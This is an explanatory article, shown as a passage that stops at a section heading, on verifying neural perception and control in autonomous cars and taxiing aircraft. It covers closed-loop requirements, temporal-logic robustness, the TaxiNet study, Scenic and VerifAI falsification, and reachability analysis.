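# Verifying neural perception and control components inside the systems that use them

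## Why a neural network has to be judged inside its control loop

Self-driving cars and aircraft that taxi without a pilot commonly contain a neural network, a program that learns its behaviour from training examples instead of following written rules. The network may estimate a position from camera images or choose the steering command itself. Either way, this neural component is one part of a larger machine. Verification is the attempt to establish, by testing or mathematical proof, that a system behaves as its designers require, but it is often unclear what to require of a neural component. A wrong output does no harm until another part of the machine acts on it, and many wrong outputs have no consequence. Researchers therefore often check the network together with the sensor that feeds it and the vehicle it moves.

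### One step around the loop

*Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (Watson, Alur and colleagues, 2025) divides an autonomous system into four parts. A sensor, such as a camera or a lidar (which measures distance with laser light), takes a reading of the world. A perception network uses the reading to estimate the state, meaning the few numbers that matter for the task, such as position and speed. A controller turns the estimate into a command. The dynamics, or physics of the vehicle, turn the command into a new state, and the sensor takes its next reading.

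A car is travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) towards a pedestrian 30 m ahead, and its camera delivers 20 frames a second. The network processes one image and reports a pedestrian at 30 m. The controller's rule is to brake at 8 m/s² for any pedestrian at 30 m or less, so it applies the brakes. One twentieth of a second later, the car has moved 0.99 m, its speed has dropped to 19.6 m/s, and the camera takes a new image from the new position.

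A neural network that helps drive a car runs in a closed loop, meaning that its outputs affect its later inputs. If the network misses a pedestrian, for example, the next image is taken from a slightly different place and at a different speed than if it had detected the pedestrian. The network's errors therefore help determine which images it receives next, and a fixed set of test images doesn't capture this effect. The loop also involves chance, even when the controller and physics are deterministic, because the same position can produce very different images depending on light and weather.

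### What anyone can write down

*CAMUS* (Girard-Satabin, Chihani and colleagues, 2019) explains why nobody can write a mathematical specification against which to check a pedestrian detector. The specification would have to require that the network report a pedestrian whenever an image contains one. An image is a grid of pixels, each with three colour values between 0 and 255. The set of all such grids is easy to define, but few of them make sense as pictures. No known rule picks out the ones that show a pedestrian, in any weather and from any angle, and such a rule would itself be a perfect detector.

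A formula can define a pedestrian by legs, arms, torso and head, but "leg" is as hard to define over pixels as "pedestrian". *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) calls this the grounding problem. The word is also hard to define in plain language. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) quotes the dictionary's "a person going on foot", which leaves out someone in a wheelchair, and treats an unambiguous definition as an open issue. It proposes counting the training data as part of the specification, but then anything missing from the data is also missing from the specification.

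The difficulty disappears when the inputs already have a meaning. The networks in ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones, receive distances, angles and speeds instead of images. Researchers have written specifications over those numbers and proved that the networks meet them.

For networks that receive images, *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2016) proposed specifying the whole system and leaving the component without an exact specification. In the paper's example, a car must keep a minimum distance from every object while it moves. This is a system-level requirement, a condition on what the whole machine does, and it does not refer to pixels or networks. A component specification constrains only the inputs and outputs of one part.

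Judging a network inside its control loop still requires someone to connect the system's requirements to those of its components. *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* (2024) notes that an instruction to stop at least ten feet from a pedestrian needs different kinds of requirements for perceiving, deciding and stopping. In *The missing link* (2021), Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues found that this connection was absent from published safety cases, the structured arguments manufacturers use to defend the claim that a vehicle is safe enough. One template they discuss has a limit on crashes per million miles at the top and a detector that identifies traffic lights correctly in 87% of images at the bottom, but it doesn't explain how the 87% relates to the crash rate.

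### Accuracy and braking distance

A more accurate network does not necessarily make a safer car, because the effect of missed detections depends on when they occur and how many occur in a row. Braking at 8 m/s², the car travelling at 20 m/s needs 20² / (2 × 8) = 25 m to stop. It starts braking 30 m from the pedestrian, so it has 5 m to spare. At 20 frames a second, it covers 1 m per frame. If the network misses the pedestrian only in the frame where braking should begin, the car brakes at 29 m and stops with 4 m left. If it misses ten frames in a row from that point, braking begins at 20 m and the car hits the pedestrian at about 9 m/s.

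Suppose two detectors each process 200 frames and miss ten, so both score 95%, and that the controller keeps braking once it has begun. If the first detector's misses are scattered over the approach and the second misses every frame between 30 m and 20 m, only the second car has a collision.

Misses in successive frames tend to be correlated, because the frames show the same person in the same coat under the same street lamp. If misses were independent, a detector with a 5% miss rate would miss ten times in a row with probability 0.05¹⁰, or about one in ten trillion. But Salay and colleagues point out that when a detector misses a car of unusual appearance once, it is likely to miss that car in every later frame. A 5% miss rate could even describe a detector that finds nineteen pedestrians out of twenty in every frame and never finds the twentieth.

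The number of missed detections a vehicle can tolerate depends on the system around the network. In a worked example by Salay and colleagues, a car travelling at 40 km/h approaches a stopped car, using a lidar detector that runs at 10 frames a second. Their physical analysis and simulations put the shortest dangerous interruption of braking at 0.48 seconds, or five frames. The car also has a tracker, a program that keeps a record of objects between frames and drops an object only after nine consecutive misses. It therefore takes at least 14 missed frames to cause a crash. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) reuses these thresholds in a monitor for a camera-based detector. Better brakes or a tracker that drops objects sooner would change the figure even if the network stayed the same.

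Driving simulations confirm that the duration of a perception failure matters. In *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025), the car ahead vanished from perception for more than 0.4 seconds during highway driving, and collisions followed in 27.3% of runs. Some engineers already set targets that account for duration. The pedestrian-braking system in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) has a limit of 7% on missed pedestrians within 50 m and a separate limit on misses within any five consecutive images. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) scores a missed object by the hardest braking the miss would force on the car, instead of counting misses.

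Detection can also succeed while the control loop fails. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, found that the car's radar had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The car was travelling at roughly 20 m/s, so she was more than 100 m away, several times the stopping distance. The software then kept changing its label for her between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object. With each change it discarded the record of her movement, so it could not predict that she was walking into the car's path. It recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, but a feature meant to guard against false alarms then delayed braking for one second. A tally of detected objects would have counted most of those 5.6 seconds as successful detection.

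Accuracy can still be a quick and fairly good guide for choosing among detectors. In *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving*, Schreier, Renz and colleagues (2023) put 16 lidar detectors into the same driving software and ran each over 36 simulated routes. Average precision, a standard accuracy score, had a correlation of 0.90 in absolute value with the number of collisions. Scores that measure how far detection errors alter the planned path reached only 0.65 to 0.77, though one might expect them to do better. The accuracy scores took about four minutes to compute, while a driving test took three days. However, the experiment used only one planning program, and a correlation of this kind ranks detectors by their average performance. The best of the 16 may still miss one kind of pedestrian every time, so its rank does not show that it meets a requirement never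 to hit anyone.

### Requirements, runs and robustness values

A run is one history of the loop from a starting state to the end of the period under study. A requirement is a condition that each run either satisfies or violates. Seshia and colleagues describe formal verification as a procedure that takes a model of the system, a model of its environment, and the requirement, and determines whether the system satisfies the requirement. If it does not, the procedure typically returns a counterexample, which is a run that violates the requirement.

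Falsification is the search for a run that violates the requirement. Finding one shows that the system fails, at least in the simulator, but finding none doesn't show that the system is safe, because the search may have missed a failing run. A proof covers every run that the model allows. A proof method is sound if, whenever it reports that the system is safe, no run of the model violates the requirement. A sound method may still give up without an answer, or raise an alarm about a run that could never happen. Its guarantee also applies only to the model, so if the camera is modelled badly, the proof may not hold for the real system.

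Both activities need requirements that a computer can evaluate. Signal temporal logic (STL) is a formal language for conditions on quantities that change over time. *RTAMT* (Yamaguchi, Hoxha and Ničković, 2025) sets out the grammar for a software library that checks runs against STL formulas. The simplest formulas compare a quantity with a constant, as in dist > d. Larger ones combine these comparisons with "not", "or" and "until", which can also define "and", "eventually" (written F) and "always" (written G), with a time window where needed.

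Each formula also has a robustness value ρ, which measures by how much a run satisfies or violates it. For dist > d at a single moment, ρ is the margin dist − d. "Not" reverses the sign. "Or" takes the larger of two values and "and" the smaller; "eventually" takes the largest value in its time window and "always" the smallest. For the requirement that the distance always exceed d, this gives

ρ(G(dist > d)) = the minimum over all times t of (dist(t) − d),

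the smallest margin anywhere in the run. With d = 2 m, the braking example comes out as follows.

| Frames missed in a row, from 30 m | Braking starts at | Smallest distance | Robustness value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 m | 5 m | +3 |
| 1 | 29 m | 4 m | +2 |
| 4 | 26 m | 1 m | −1 |
| 10 | 20 m | 0 m (collision) | −2 |

With four misses, the car hits nobody but still violates the requirement. The drop from +3 to +2 is also useful, even though both runs are safe, because a search program can use it to decide where to look for failures. The value does not account for collision speed, so every collision in this example scores −2, whether at walking pace or at 9 m/s.

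### TaxiNet

Much of the research on neural components in control loops uses one test case, an experimental Boeing system called TaxiNet that steers an aircraft along the centreline of a runway or taxiway. *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (Fremont, Chiu and colleagues, 2020) describes how it works. The network takes images from a forward-facing camera on the right wing and estimates the cross-track error (the aircraft's distance to the left or right of the centreline) and the heading error (the angle between the aircraft's direction and the centreline). A handwritten controller turns the two estimates into a steering angle.

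*Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) gives the equations for a small version, TinyTaxiNet, which works on greyscale images of only 8 × 16 pixels. Write p for the cross-track error, θ for the heading error, and p̂ and θ̂ for the network's estimates of them. The steering angle is

φ = −0.74 p̂ − 0.44 θ̂.

At a taxi speed of 5 m/s and with 5 m between the axles, the aircraft's distance from the centreline, p, changes at the rate 5 sin θ, and its heading relative to the centreline, θ, changes at the rate tan φ, where φ is the steering angle. If the network's estimate of p is always 2 m too high, the controller steers until the estimate is zero, and the aircraft settles on a line parallel to the centreline and 2 m away from it. Errors of the same size that changed sign from frame to frame would largely cancel in the steering.

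Boeing required the aircraft to stay within 1.5 m of the centreline, or G(|p| ≤ 1.5). The robustness value of this requirement is 1.5 minus the largest deviation in the run, so a run with a largest deviation of 1.1 m scores +0.4 and one with a largest deviation of 3 m scores −1.5. For runs that start up to 8 m off the centreline, Fremont and colleagues used F[0,10] G(|p| ≤ 1.5), which requires the aircraft to come within 1.5 m during the first ten seconds and stay there. To locate the fault, they repeated the failing closed-loop runs with the true position and heading in place of the network's estimates. Every run then met the requirement, so the failures came from the network and the controller was adequate.

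Camera-based taxiing has improved since. *Filtering Framework for Aircraft Localization During Taxiing Using Semantic Segmentation* (Prince, Bruvik and colleagues, 2026) reports a median cross-track error of 0.07 m over 60 test trajectories. This is well below 1.5 m, but a median gives little information about the largest error, and a requirement that must always hold depends on the largest deviation. The older system remains a standard problem for verification tools, and *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) includes an image-based taxiing controller as a benchmark.

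### Four kinds of answer

Researchers who agree that a network should be judged inside its control loop disagree about which kind of result can support a claim of safety. The methods themselves are compatible. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) treats falsification and the estimation of failure probability as separate tasks, and the textbook *Algorithms for Validation* (Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues) adds reachability to the same framework.

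Falsification produces counterexamples. In *VERIFAI*, Dreossi, Fremont and colleagues (2019) used the toolkit of that name, which takes its test situations from programs in a language called Scenic. They found that a network overlooked traffic cones in front of an orange car, so the simulated vehicle changed lanes too late and crashed. An engineer can replay that run and work on the cause. In *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components*, Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu (2018) say that this approach is very useful for debugging, but that it is unclear how it could provide a guarantee.

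Reachability analysis computes a set that contains every state the system can get into. It needs a mathematical model of what the camera will see. Watson and colleagues object that realistic sensors are hard to model and that analyzing the network itself generally works only for networks of modest size.

Another approach is to derive a specification for the network from the system requirement, ideally the weakest assumption about perception that still keeps the vehicle safe. Păsăreanu and colleagues favour dividing the guarantees between the network and the rest of the system. In their example, the braking system guarantees a stop within three seconds if the network reports a red light, and the network guarantees a correct report for images in certain regions of the image space. For those images, the two guarantees together imply that the car stops. Watson and colleagues reply that real networks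 do violate their guarantees, and that the method then gives no measure of how unsafe the car has become.

They compute a probability of failure from measured error rates instead, which works for a network of any size. The result is only as accurate as those measurements. TaxiNet's heading estimates were correct for 91.25% of images in a bright data set and 53.87% in a dark one, so the computed probability depends heavily on the lighting in the images.

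## Searching for failures in simulation with Scenic and VerifAI

A falsifier can look for a failing run just by starting the system in some situation and checking what happens. Seshia, Fremont, Dreossi and colleagues, most of them at the University of California, built the Scenic language and the VerifAI toolkit around this approach. VerifAI checks a system-level requirement and treats the simulator as a black box, sending in a situation and getting back a record of how everything moved. So users don't have to write down the vehicle's equations or look inside the network. The search procedure is the same for a larger network, though the network takes longer to run.

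VerifAI searches semantic features, which are meaningful parameters of a scene such as the time of day or the position of a car, and the simulator turns them into images. Six features were enough for the TaxiNet aircraft. Searching pixel by pixel would be hopeless because there are too many possible images. In *Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components*, Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia (2017) put the number of possible 1000 × 600 colour images at 256^1,800,000, which has more than four million digits.

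Semantic features also keep the search to situations that could really arise. For example, an aircraft will certainly taxi at four in the afternoon under a clear sky. Other researchers have fooled networks by altering individual pixels, but a camera on a real runway would never capture most of those images.

### A scenario program

A Scenic program defines a probability distribution over situations. The program below describes a badly parked car that pulls out as the test car approaches. Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) use this situation to introduce the language in *Scenic*.

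```
model scenic.domains.driving.model

behavior PullOut(gap):
    while (distance from self to ego) > gap:
        wait
    do FollowLaneBehavior()

ego = new Car with behavior SystemUnderTest()
spot = new OrientedPoint on visible curb
parked = new Car left of spot by 0.5,
    facing Range(10, 20) deg relative to roadDirection,
    with behavior PullOut(Range(10, 25))
require (distance from ego to parked) > 30
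```

The car named `ego` carries the camera, and `SystemUnderTest` is a placeholder for the software that drives it. The program gives `ego` no position, so Scenic puts it at a random point on the road, facing the way the traffic goes. `Range(10, 20)` is a distribution in which every value from 10 to 20 is equally likely. (The keyword `new` arrived with version 3 of Scenic, so programs in older papers lack it.)

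The next lines use spatial relations to position the second car. Scenic picks a random point on the stretch of kerb that `ego` can see, places the car half a metre to the left of it, and turns the car 10 to 20 degrees away from the direction of the road. The position of the car's centre depends on the car's width, which depends on the model of car Scenic has picked. Scenic works out the order of these calculations itself.

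The `require` line is a hard constraint, which every scene must satisfy. Scenic also enforces some constraints automatically, for example that no two objects overlap. A soft constraint such as `require[0.5]` only has to hold with a probability of at least 0.5.

`PullOut` is a behaviour, a small program that controls one object during the simulation. At each time step Scenic collects the next action from every behaviour, passes the actions to the simulator, advances the simulation by one step and reads back the new positions. Here the parked car does nothing until `ego` comes within the chosen gap, then drives off along the lane.

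To produce a scene, Scenic runs the program, makes each random choice and checks the constraints. If the scene violates any of them, Scenic discards it and starts again, a method called rejection sampling. The accepted scenes follow exactly the distribution the program describes. For example, if x is uniform between 0 and 1 and the program requires x > 0.5, the accepted values of x are uniform between 0.5 and 1.

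Rejection sampling can be slow, and it never ends if no scene can satisfy the constraints. Scenic therefore rules out some positions in advance. A car that has to fit on the road can't have its centre at the edge, so Scenic shrinks the area it draws the centre from. If a car must reach a junction within 10 seconds and can't exceed 12 m/s, it has to start within 120 m of the junction. In Fremont and colleagues' experiments, such pruning could cut the number of attempts by a factor of three or more, and every reasonable scenario took at most a few hundred attempts, or a few seconds, to produce a scene.

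The user connects Scenic to a simulator, which handles the graphics and physics, and the same driving program can run in several simulators. The driving benchmark *ScenicRules* (2026) uses Scenic.

### One pass through VerifAI's loop

In one experiment in the Scenic paper, a test car turns right at a junction while another car runs a red light. Three features vary: the speed of the crossing car (5 to 12 m/s), the distance between the cars when the test car's light turns green (10 to 20 m), and the junction. The requirement is that the cars always stay more than 5 m apart.

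Suppose VerifAI's sampler, the part that chooses what to try next, picks 9 m/s, 14 m and a particular junction. VerifAI sends these values to CARLA, a driving simulator, which builds the scene, runs the control loop through the scenario and returns the paths of both cars. A monitor then computes the robustness value. If the cars were 3.8 m apart at their closest, the value is 3.8 − 5 = −1.2. The monitor uses metric temporal logic, which is closely related to STL and expresses this requirement in the same way. The value goes back to the sampler, which may use it to choose the next three features. Because the value is negative, VerifAI also records the run in an error table, which has one row for each failure and one column for each feature.

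Fremont and colleagues ran 2,000 simulations on each of two maps, and about 21% of the simulations on one map and 17% on the other violated the requirement. The recorded values showed that failures depended mostly on the distance at which the light changed. Failures were most frequent at junctions of four-lane roads with a turning radius of about 6.5 m, where both cars often merged into the same lane at once. The driving software had a planner and a controller but no perception, so the search found a fault in the planning.

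### How the sampler chooses the next point

A passive sampler ignores the results of earlier runs. The simplest kind draws every feature at random, which leaves clusters and gaps. The Halton sampler spreads its points more evenly. For the i-th run it writes i in a prime base, reverses the digits and puts them behind the point. In base 2, the number 4 is 100, which becomes 0.001, or 1/8. Each feature gets its own prime. With base 2 for a time between 6:00 and 18:00, and base 3 for a starting position up to 8 m either side of a runway's centreline, the first five runs are:

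| Run | Base 2 | Time of day | Base 3 | Starting position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 12:00 | 1/3 | 2.7 m left |
| 2 | 1/4 | 9:00 | 2/3 | 2.7 m right |
| 3 | 3/4 | 15:00 | 1/9 | 6.2 m left |
| 4 | 1/8 | 7:30 | 4/9 | 0.9 m left |
| 5 | 5/8 | 13:30 | 7/9 | 4.4 m right |

Mathematicians measure evenness by discrepancy. For m points in a space scaled to volume 1, it is

D = the largest value, over all boxes B, of | (number of points in B) / m − volume of B |.

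D stays low for any number of Halton points, so a user can stop sampling at any time and still have covered the space evenly. Halton sampling is the default when a Scenic program passes some of its features to VerifAI.

An active sampler uses the robustness values to choose later samples. The cross-entropy sampler divides the range of each feature into buckets and gives each bucket a probability. When a run fails, the sampler raises the probability of the buckets that the run came from. Suppose a feature has five buckets, each with probability 0.2, and each update multiplies all five probabilities by 0.9, then adds 0.1 to that of the bucket that produced the failure. After one failure, that bucket has probability 0.28 and the others have 0.18. After a second failure in the same bucket, its probability rises to 0.352. The samples gradually concentrate where the system fails. An engineer who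 suspects a weak spot can start with unequal probabilities. By default, a scene that breaks a Scenic constraint does not change the probabilities.

Bayesian optimisation builds a statistical model of the robustness value from the runs so far. The model predicts the value at each untried point, with a degree of uncertainty, and the sampler picks a point where a low value seems likely or the uncertainty is high. Choosing each point this way takes more computation, which is worthwhile when each simulation is slow. VerifAI's documentation, *Search Techniques*, lists simulated annealing as a third active method.

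Viswanadha, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Parallel and Multi-Objective Falsification with Scenic and VerifAI*, made it possible to run simulations in parallel and to search on several requirements at once, ranked by importance. For searches on several requirements, VerifAI has a multi-armed bandit sampler, named after the problem of choosing among slot machines with unknown odds. Its reward is higher for situations that do badly on several measures together, with priority for the more important measures, as *A Scenario-Based Platform for Testing Autonomous Vehicle Behavior Prediction Models in Simulation* (2021) explains.

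Dreossi and colleagues note that active samplers, which use feedback, are efficient at generating failures that resemble one another, while passive samplers suit a user who wants a varied set. An engineer who wants to find everything wrong with a system may therefore do better with a passive method such as Halton sampling.

### Searching only where perception matters

Rendering images and running a network on them takes time, and in many situations the network's answer makes no difference. Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia use this to shrink the search. They first replace the network with a perfect one that always answers correctly, and find the set of starting situations U⁺ from which the system meets its requirement. Then they replace it with one that is always wrong, and find the corresponding set U⁻. Neither step needs any images. The region of uncertainty is

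U⁺ \ U⁻,

the situations that are safe with perfect perception and unsafe with the worst. Outside U⁺ the system fails even if it sees perfectly, so the fault lies elsewhere. Inside U⁻ it is safe even if it sees nothing correctly. Only in the remaining region is it worth looking for errors in the real network.

They tried this on an automatic braking system approaching a stationary car. Radar measures the distance up to 30 m. Beyond that, the system relies on a camera and an image classifier to warn of an obstacle. The starting speed ranged from 0 to 40 mph and the starting distance from 0 to 60 m. The requirement was that the car never hit the obstacle.

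To find errors in the classifier, they generated pictures of a car on a desert road, varying the car's sideways position, its distance and the brightness. From 1,000 of these pictures they built a rough map of where AlexNet, an image classifier, failed to see the car. AlexNet tended to recognise cars in either lane and miss cars in the middle of the road, perhaps because its training images included too few of those.

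The last step combines the two halves. At 25 mph and 40 m, with a dim picture of a car in the middle of the road, the full system had a robustness value of −24.60. The distance in this model evidently keeps falling below zero after a collision. At 27 mph and 45 m the value was −23.86, but moving the car in the picture to one side, where AlexNet recognised it, raised the value to +9.09. Some errors did no harm: at 25 mph and 45 m the classifier also missed the car, and the system still scored +7.67. A second classifier, Inception-v3, missed a car at 4.88 m, where only the radar matters.

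The method assumes that a network is most dangerous when it is always wrong. This is reasonable for a brake that responds to a single yes or no, but not in every case. In the Uber crash, the system erased the pedestrian's history each time it changed the label, so a constant wrong label might have been less harmful than a changing one. The tools also find U⁺ and U⁻ by sampling, so the border of the region is approximate.

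### The TaxiNet study of 2020

The most complete published trial of these tools is the TaxiNet study. Boeing gave the Berkeley team its experimental network without revealing which images it had used for training, so the team didn't know where the gaps might be. They connected VerifAI to the flight simulator X-Plane and wrote a Scenic program for normal operation. The program chose the time of day uniformly between 6 am and 6 pm. With probability 2/3 there was no rain and six cloud types were equally likely; otherwise it rained, and only clouds suitable for rain could appear. The aircraft started up to 8 m to either side of the centreline, up to 2,000 m along the runway and up to 30° off course, and each run lasted 30 seconds. The aircraft had to get within 1.5 m of the centreline in ten seconds and stay there, which was possible from every start.

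Fremont and colleagues simulated over 4,000 random runs. TaxiNet met the requirement in 55% of them, and the aircraft left the runway in 9.1%. These figures depend on the distribution in the Scenic program, which includes many awkward starting positions, so they aren't estimates of how often the aircraft would fail in service.

Plotting the robustness value against each feature revealed several causes of failure. TaxiNet failed consistently in the early morning, when the light was dim. The aircraft also veered off completely when it started between about 1,350 and 1,500 m along the runway. The airport map showed that another runway crosses this one at about 1,450 m, and in the simulated images the crossing hid both the centreline and the edge markings.

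A third pattern was harder to explain. At 8 am TaxiNet did much worse under dark clouds than under a clear sky, but at 2 pm it did worse under the clear sky, although the picture was bright and sharp. The team noticed that the aircraft's shadow entered the picture shortly after noon and moved across it during the afternoon. To test whether the shadow was the cause, they ran a cloudless scenario with and without shadows, varying only the time of day. The erratic afternoon results disappeared when shadows were switched off.

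The team then retrained the network on images drawn from Scenic programs, keeping the number of images and the training settings the same.

| Network | Runs that met the requirement | Runs that left the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 55% | 9.1% |
| Retrained on random scenes | 82% | 3.9% |
| Retrained on Halton scenes | 83% | 0.6% |
| Retrained with extra scenes from the crossing and the start of the runway | 86% | 0.5% |

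Retraining on general scenes removed the dependence on time of day and clouds but did not solve the problem at the crossing. For the last network, the team increased the share of training scenes set in the 400 m around the crossing from 20% to 50%. The aircraft then rarely left the runway there, though it still typically strayed by several metres. On the rest of the runway, this network did worse than the other retrained networks.

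They had found the crossing by looking at graphs, but the cross-entropy sampler could also find it. After about 1,200 runs with the first retrained network, the sampler assigned about 79% probability to starting points between 1,400 and 1,600 m and 16% to those between 1,200 and 1,400 m.

Feeding failures back into training did not always help. In an appendix, Fremont and colleagues report further training the network that scored 82%, using 20% more images. Its score rose to 85% when the extra images came from general scenes, stayed at 82% when they came from the failure distribution the cross-entropy sampler had learned, and fell to 73% when they came from the crossing alone. The researchers call their best network's 14% failure rate "clearly not good enough" for a safety-critical system, but note that TaxiNet was a prototype that nobody intended to deploy.

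Targeted repair worked better for a car detector in the Scenic paper. The detector had reported three cars in a picture that showed one. Fremont and colleagues wrote variants of the scene that each changed some features and kept the rest, then generated 150 pictures from each variant. Changing the background made little difference, but the model of the car, its closeness to the camera and the angle of view seemed to contribute to the error. When the team replaced 10% of the training pictures with pictures of nearby cars, precision, the share of reported cars that are real, rose from 82.9% to 87.4% on a general test set. When they used cropped, flipped and blurred copies of the original picture instead, precision fell to 78.7%, presumably because the network overfitted to that picture. The team tested the detector alone, outside any control loop.

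### Newer ways to search

VerifAI's samplers usually fix the features before a run begins. Chang, Vargas and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Falsification of Dynamic Driving Scenarios*, trained a falsifier that acts throughout the run. It drives one car in the traffic and chooses acceleration and steering at every step, based on 346 numbers that include lidar readings. Its goal is to make other vehicles come too close to one another while it keeps a safe distance itself. With φ₀ for its own safety and φ₁, φ₂ and so on for the safety of the others, the goal is

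F(¬φ₁ or ¬φ₂ or …) and G φ₀.

The second half rules out simply ramming somebody. The falsifier was trained by reinforcement learning, which means training by reward. It received small rewards for speed and progress during the run and a final reward that depended on whether it had reached the goal. It was compared with cross-entropy sampling, using 1,000 runs in each of two scenarios, a line of cars in a single lane and a motorway with several lanes.

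| Scenario | Method | Failures found | Seconds per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single lane | Cross-entropy | 528 | 3.6 |
| Single lane | Reinforcement learning | 104 | 7.3 |
| Several lanes | Cross-entropy | 118 | 2.2 |
| Several lanes | Reinforcement learning | 155 | 7.2 |

On the motorway, the falsifier trained with reinforcement learning found more failures per run than the older cross-entropy method, and its failures scored higher on a measure of how dangerous the crash was (0.40 against 0.23). But its runs took over three times as long, so it found only about 77 failures per hour of simulation, compared with about 190 for cross-entropy. The system under test was a cruise control that can change lanes and has no perception network, so the experiment doesn't show how well such a falsifier would find errors in interpreting images.

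Someone has to write a Scenic program by hand, and the search stays within the kind of situation it describes. In *System-level simulation-based verification of Autonomous Driving Systems with the VIVAS framework*, Goyal, Griggio and Tonetta (2025), of the Italian research institute Fondazione Bruno Kessler, generate the situations automatically. Their simplified model of a motorway has a three-by-three grid of cells around the test car and two other cars that move between the cells. They choose a sequence of positions, such as one car drawing ahead on the left and then cutting in. They then try to prove that the sequence can never happen, using a model checker, which is a program that examines the possible runs of a model. If the sequence is possible, the checker returns a run as a counterexample, and that run becomes the test scenario.

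They selected 144 of 4,096 possible sequences and ran each in CARLA under every combination of four kinds of weather and three starting arrangements. This gave 1,728 runs for each of four AI driving agents that other researchers had built for a public competition.

| Agent | Runs with a crash into a car ahead | Runs that missed the destination | Sequences that occurred in CARLA (of 144) |
|---|---|---|---|
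| Interfuser | 253 | 229 | 90 |
| TF++ | 228 | 230 | 86 |
| LAV | 222 | 743 | 35 |
| TCP | 19 | 1,020 | 64 |

TCP crashed least because it stopped whenever another car came up beside it. In one sequence, two cars cut in front of Interfuser, one from each side. At night in heavy rain, Interfuser kept its throttle open after the second car had entered its lane, and hit that car. It did not crash in the same sequence in the other three kinds of weather. Weather in CARLA affects the camera images but not tyre grip, which suggests that perception caused the crash.

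This approach shows which kinds of situation a system has been through, as well as which ones it failed. That record was incomplete, as the last column of the table shows. Many planned sequences never occurred in the simulator because the agents' speeds varied and the simulated cars accelerated and braked much harder than the simplified model allowed. Of Interfuser's 253 crashes, only 81 happened in runs that followed the planned sequence.

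### What an unsuccessful search is worth

Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu's objection that a search gives no guarantee applies to all of these methods. Suppose a system fails only when each of six features lies in one particular tenth of its range. Only one situation in a million (0.1⁶) meets that condition, so 4,000 random runs have about a 0.4% chance of hitting one. An active sampler improves the odds only if the robustness value falls as the search gets closer to a failure, which doesn't happen when the error is isolated. Random runs can bound the probability of failure under the program's own distribution, but a tight bound requires a very large number of runs. No sampler can find a failure that depends on something the program never varies, such as snow on the runway or other aircraft, both of which the TaxiNet program left out.

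Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia accept that for systems with black-box parts, "one cannot expect to prove system correctness". They argue for searching anyway because it works on systems for which nobody has a proof and finds faults engineers can repair. The TaxiNet study supports this. The original system violated its requirement in 45% of runs, so no sound method could have proved it safe, and Boeing needed to know why it failed. A failing run is also equally useful whether or not the search was thorough. *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) took scenarios from the simulator to a real test track.

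The objection matters most once the faults are repaired and the search finds no more. Falsification then provides only the number of runs and the range of situations they covered. Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia suggest that their division of the problem could also yield a proof, if a verifier could prove the system safe in the situations where the network's output makes no difference and another method could cover the whole region of uncertainty instead of sampling it.

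## Proving safety by computing every reachable state

Unlike a search, reachability analysis covers every run at once, because it computes with whole sets of states instead of single ones.

Adaptive cruise control is a standard test problem for this approach. A neural network with five layers of 20 neurons sets a car's acceleration ten times a second. Another car is 79 to 100 m ahead and begins to brake at about 2 m/s², with both cars initially travelling at 30 to 32 m/s. For the next five seconds, the gap must never fall below 10 m plus the distance the following car covers in 1.4 seconds. The starting positions and speeds can take any value in their ranges, so there are infinitely many possible runs. In *Closing the Loop*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) proved in half a second of computing that none of them violates the requirement.

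*Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) points out that no finite batch of simulations can prove a system safe. Tools for reachability analysis come from research groups around Matthias Althoff in Munich, Taylor Johnson at Vanderbilt, Christian Schilling in Aalborg, Huan Zhang in Illinois, and Clark Barrett and Mykel Kochenderfer at Stanford. Most of this work concerns controllers that read the state directly as numbers, such as distance and speed, so it doesn't require a model of a camera.

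### One control cycle

Let f stand for one full step of the loop, including both the controller and the physics. Everett, Habibi and colleagues (2021), in *Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops*, define the reachable sets step by step from the set of allowed starts X₀:

R₀ = X₀, and Rₜ₊₁ = { f(x) : x in Rₜ }.

Computing these sets exactly is rarely practical. Many networks use the ReLU function, which passes positive numbers through unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The exact set of outputs of such a network can have up to 2ᵛ pieces, where v is the number of neurons. For 500 neurons, that is more than 10¹⁵⁰. The tools therefore compute an over-approximation, a simpler set that contains the true one and usually some extra states. If the over-approximation never includes an unsafe state, neither does the true set. To prove that the system reaches a goal, the tools must show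 that the whole over-approximation lies inside the goal at some step.

*Open- and Closed-Loop Neural Network Verification using Polynomial Zonotopes* (Kochdumper, Schilling and colleagues, 2022) describes a typical cycle. The program takes the current set of states and computes a set that contains every command the network could give for them. It then pairs the states with the commands and applies the equations of motion to each pair. A digital controller holds its command constant until the next update, so the program can treat the command as one more state variable whose rate of change is zero. The calculation produces the set of states at the next update and a set covering all the moments in between, in case the vehicle crosses the unsafe region between updates. The program checks both sets against the unsafe region, drops the old commands and starts the next cycle.

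The guarantee follows by induction. The first computed set contains every allowed starting state. If the set at one step contains every state the system could be in, and each operation in the cycle can add states but never lose any, then the next set contains every possible state too.

### Bounding the output of a network

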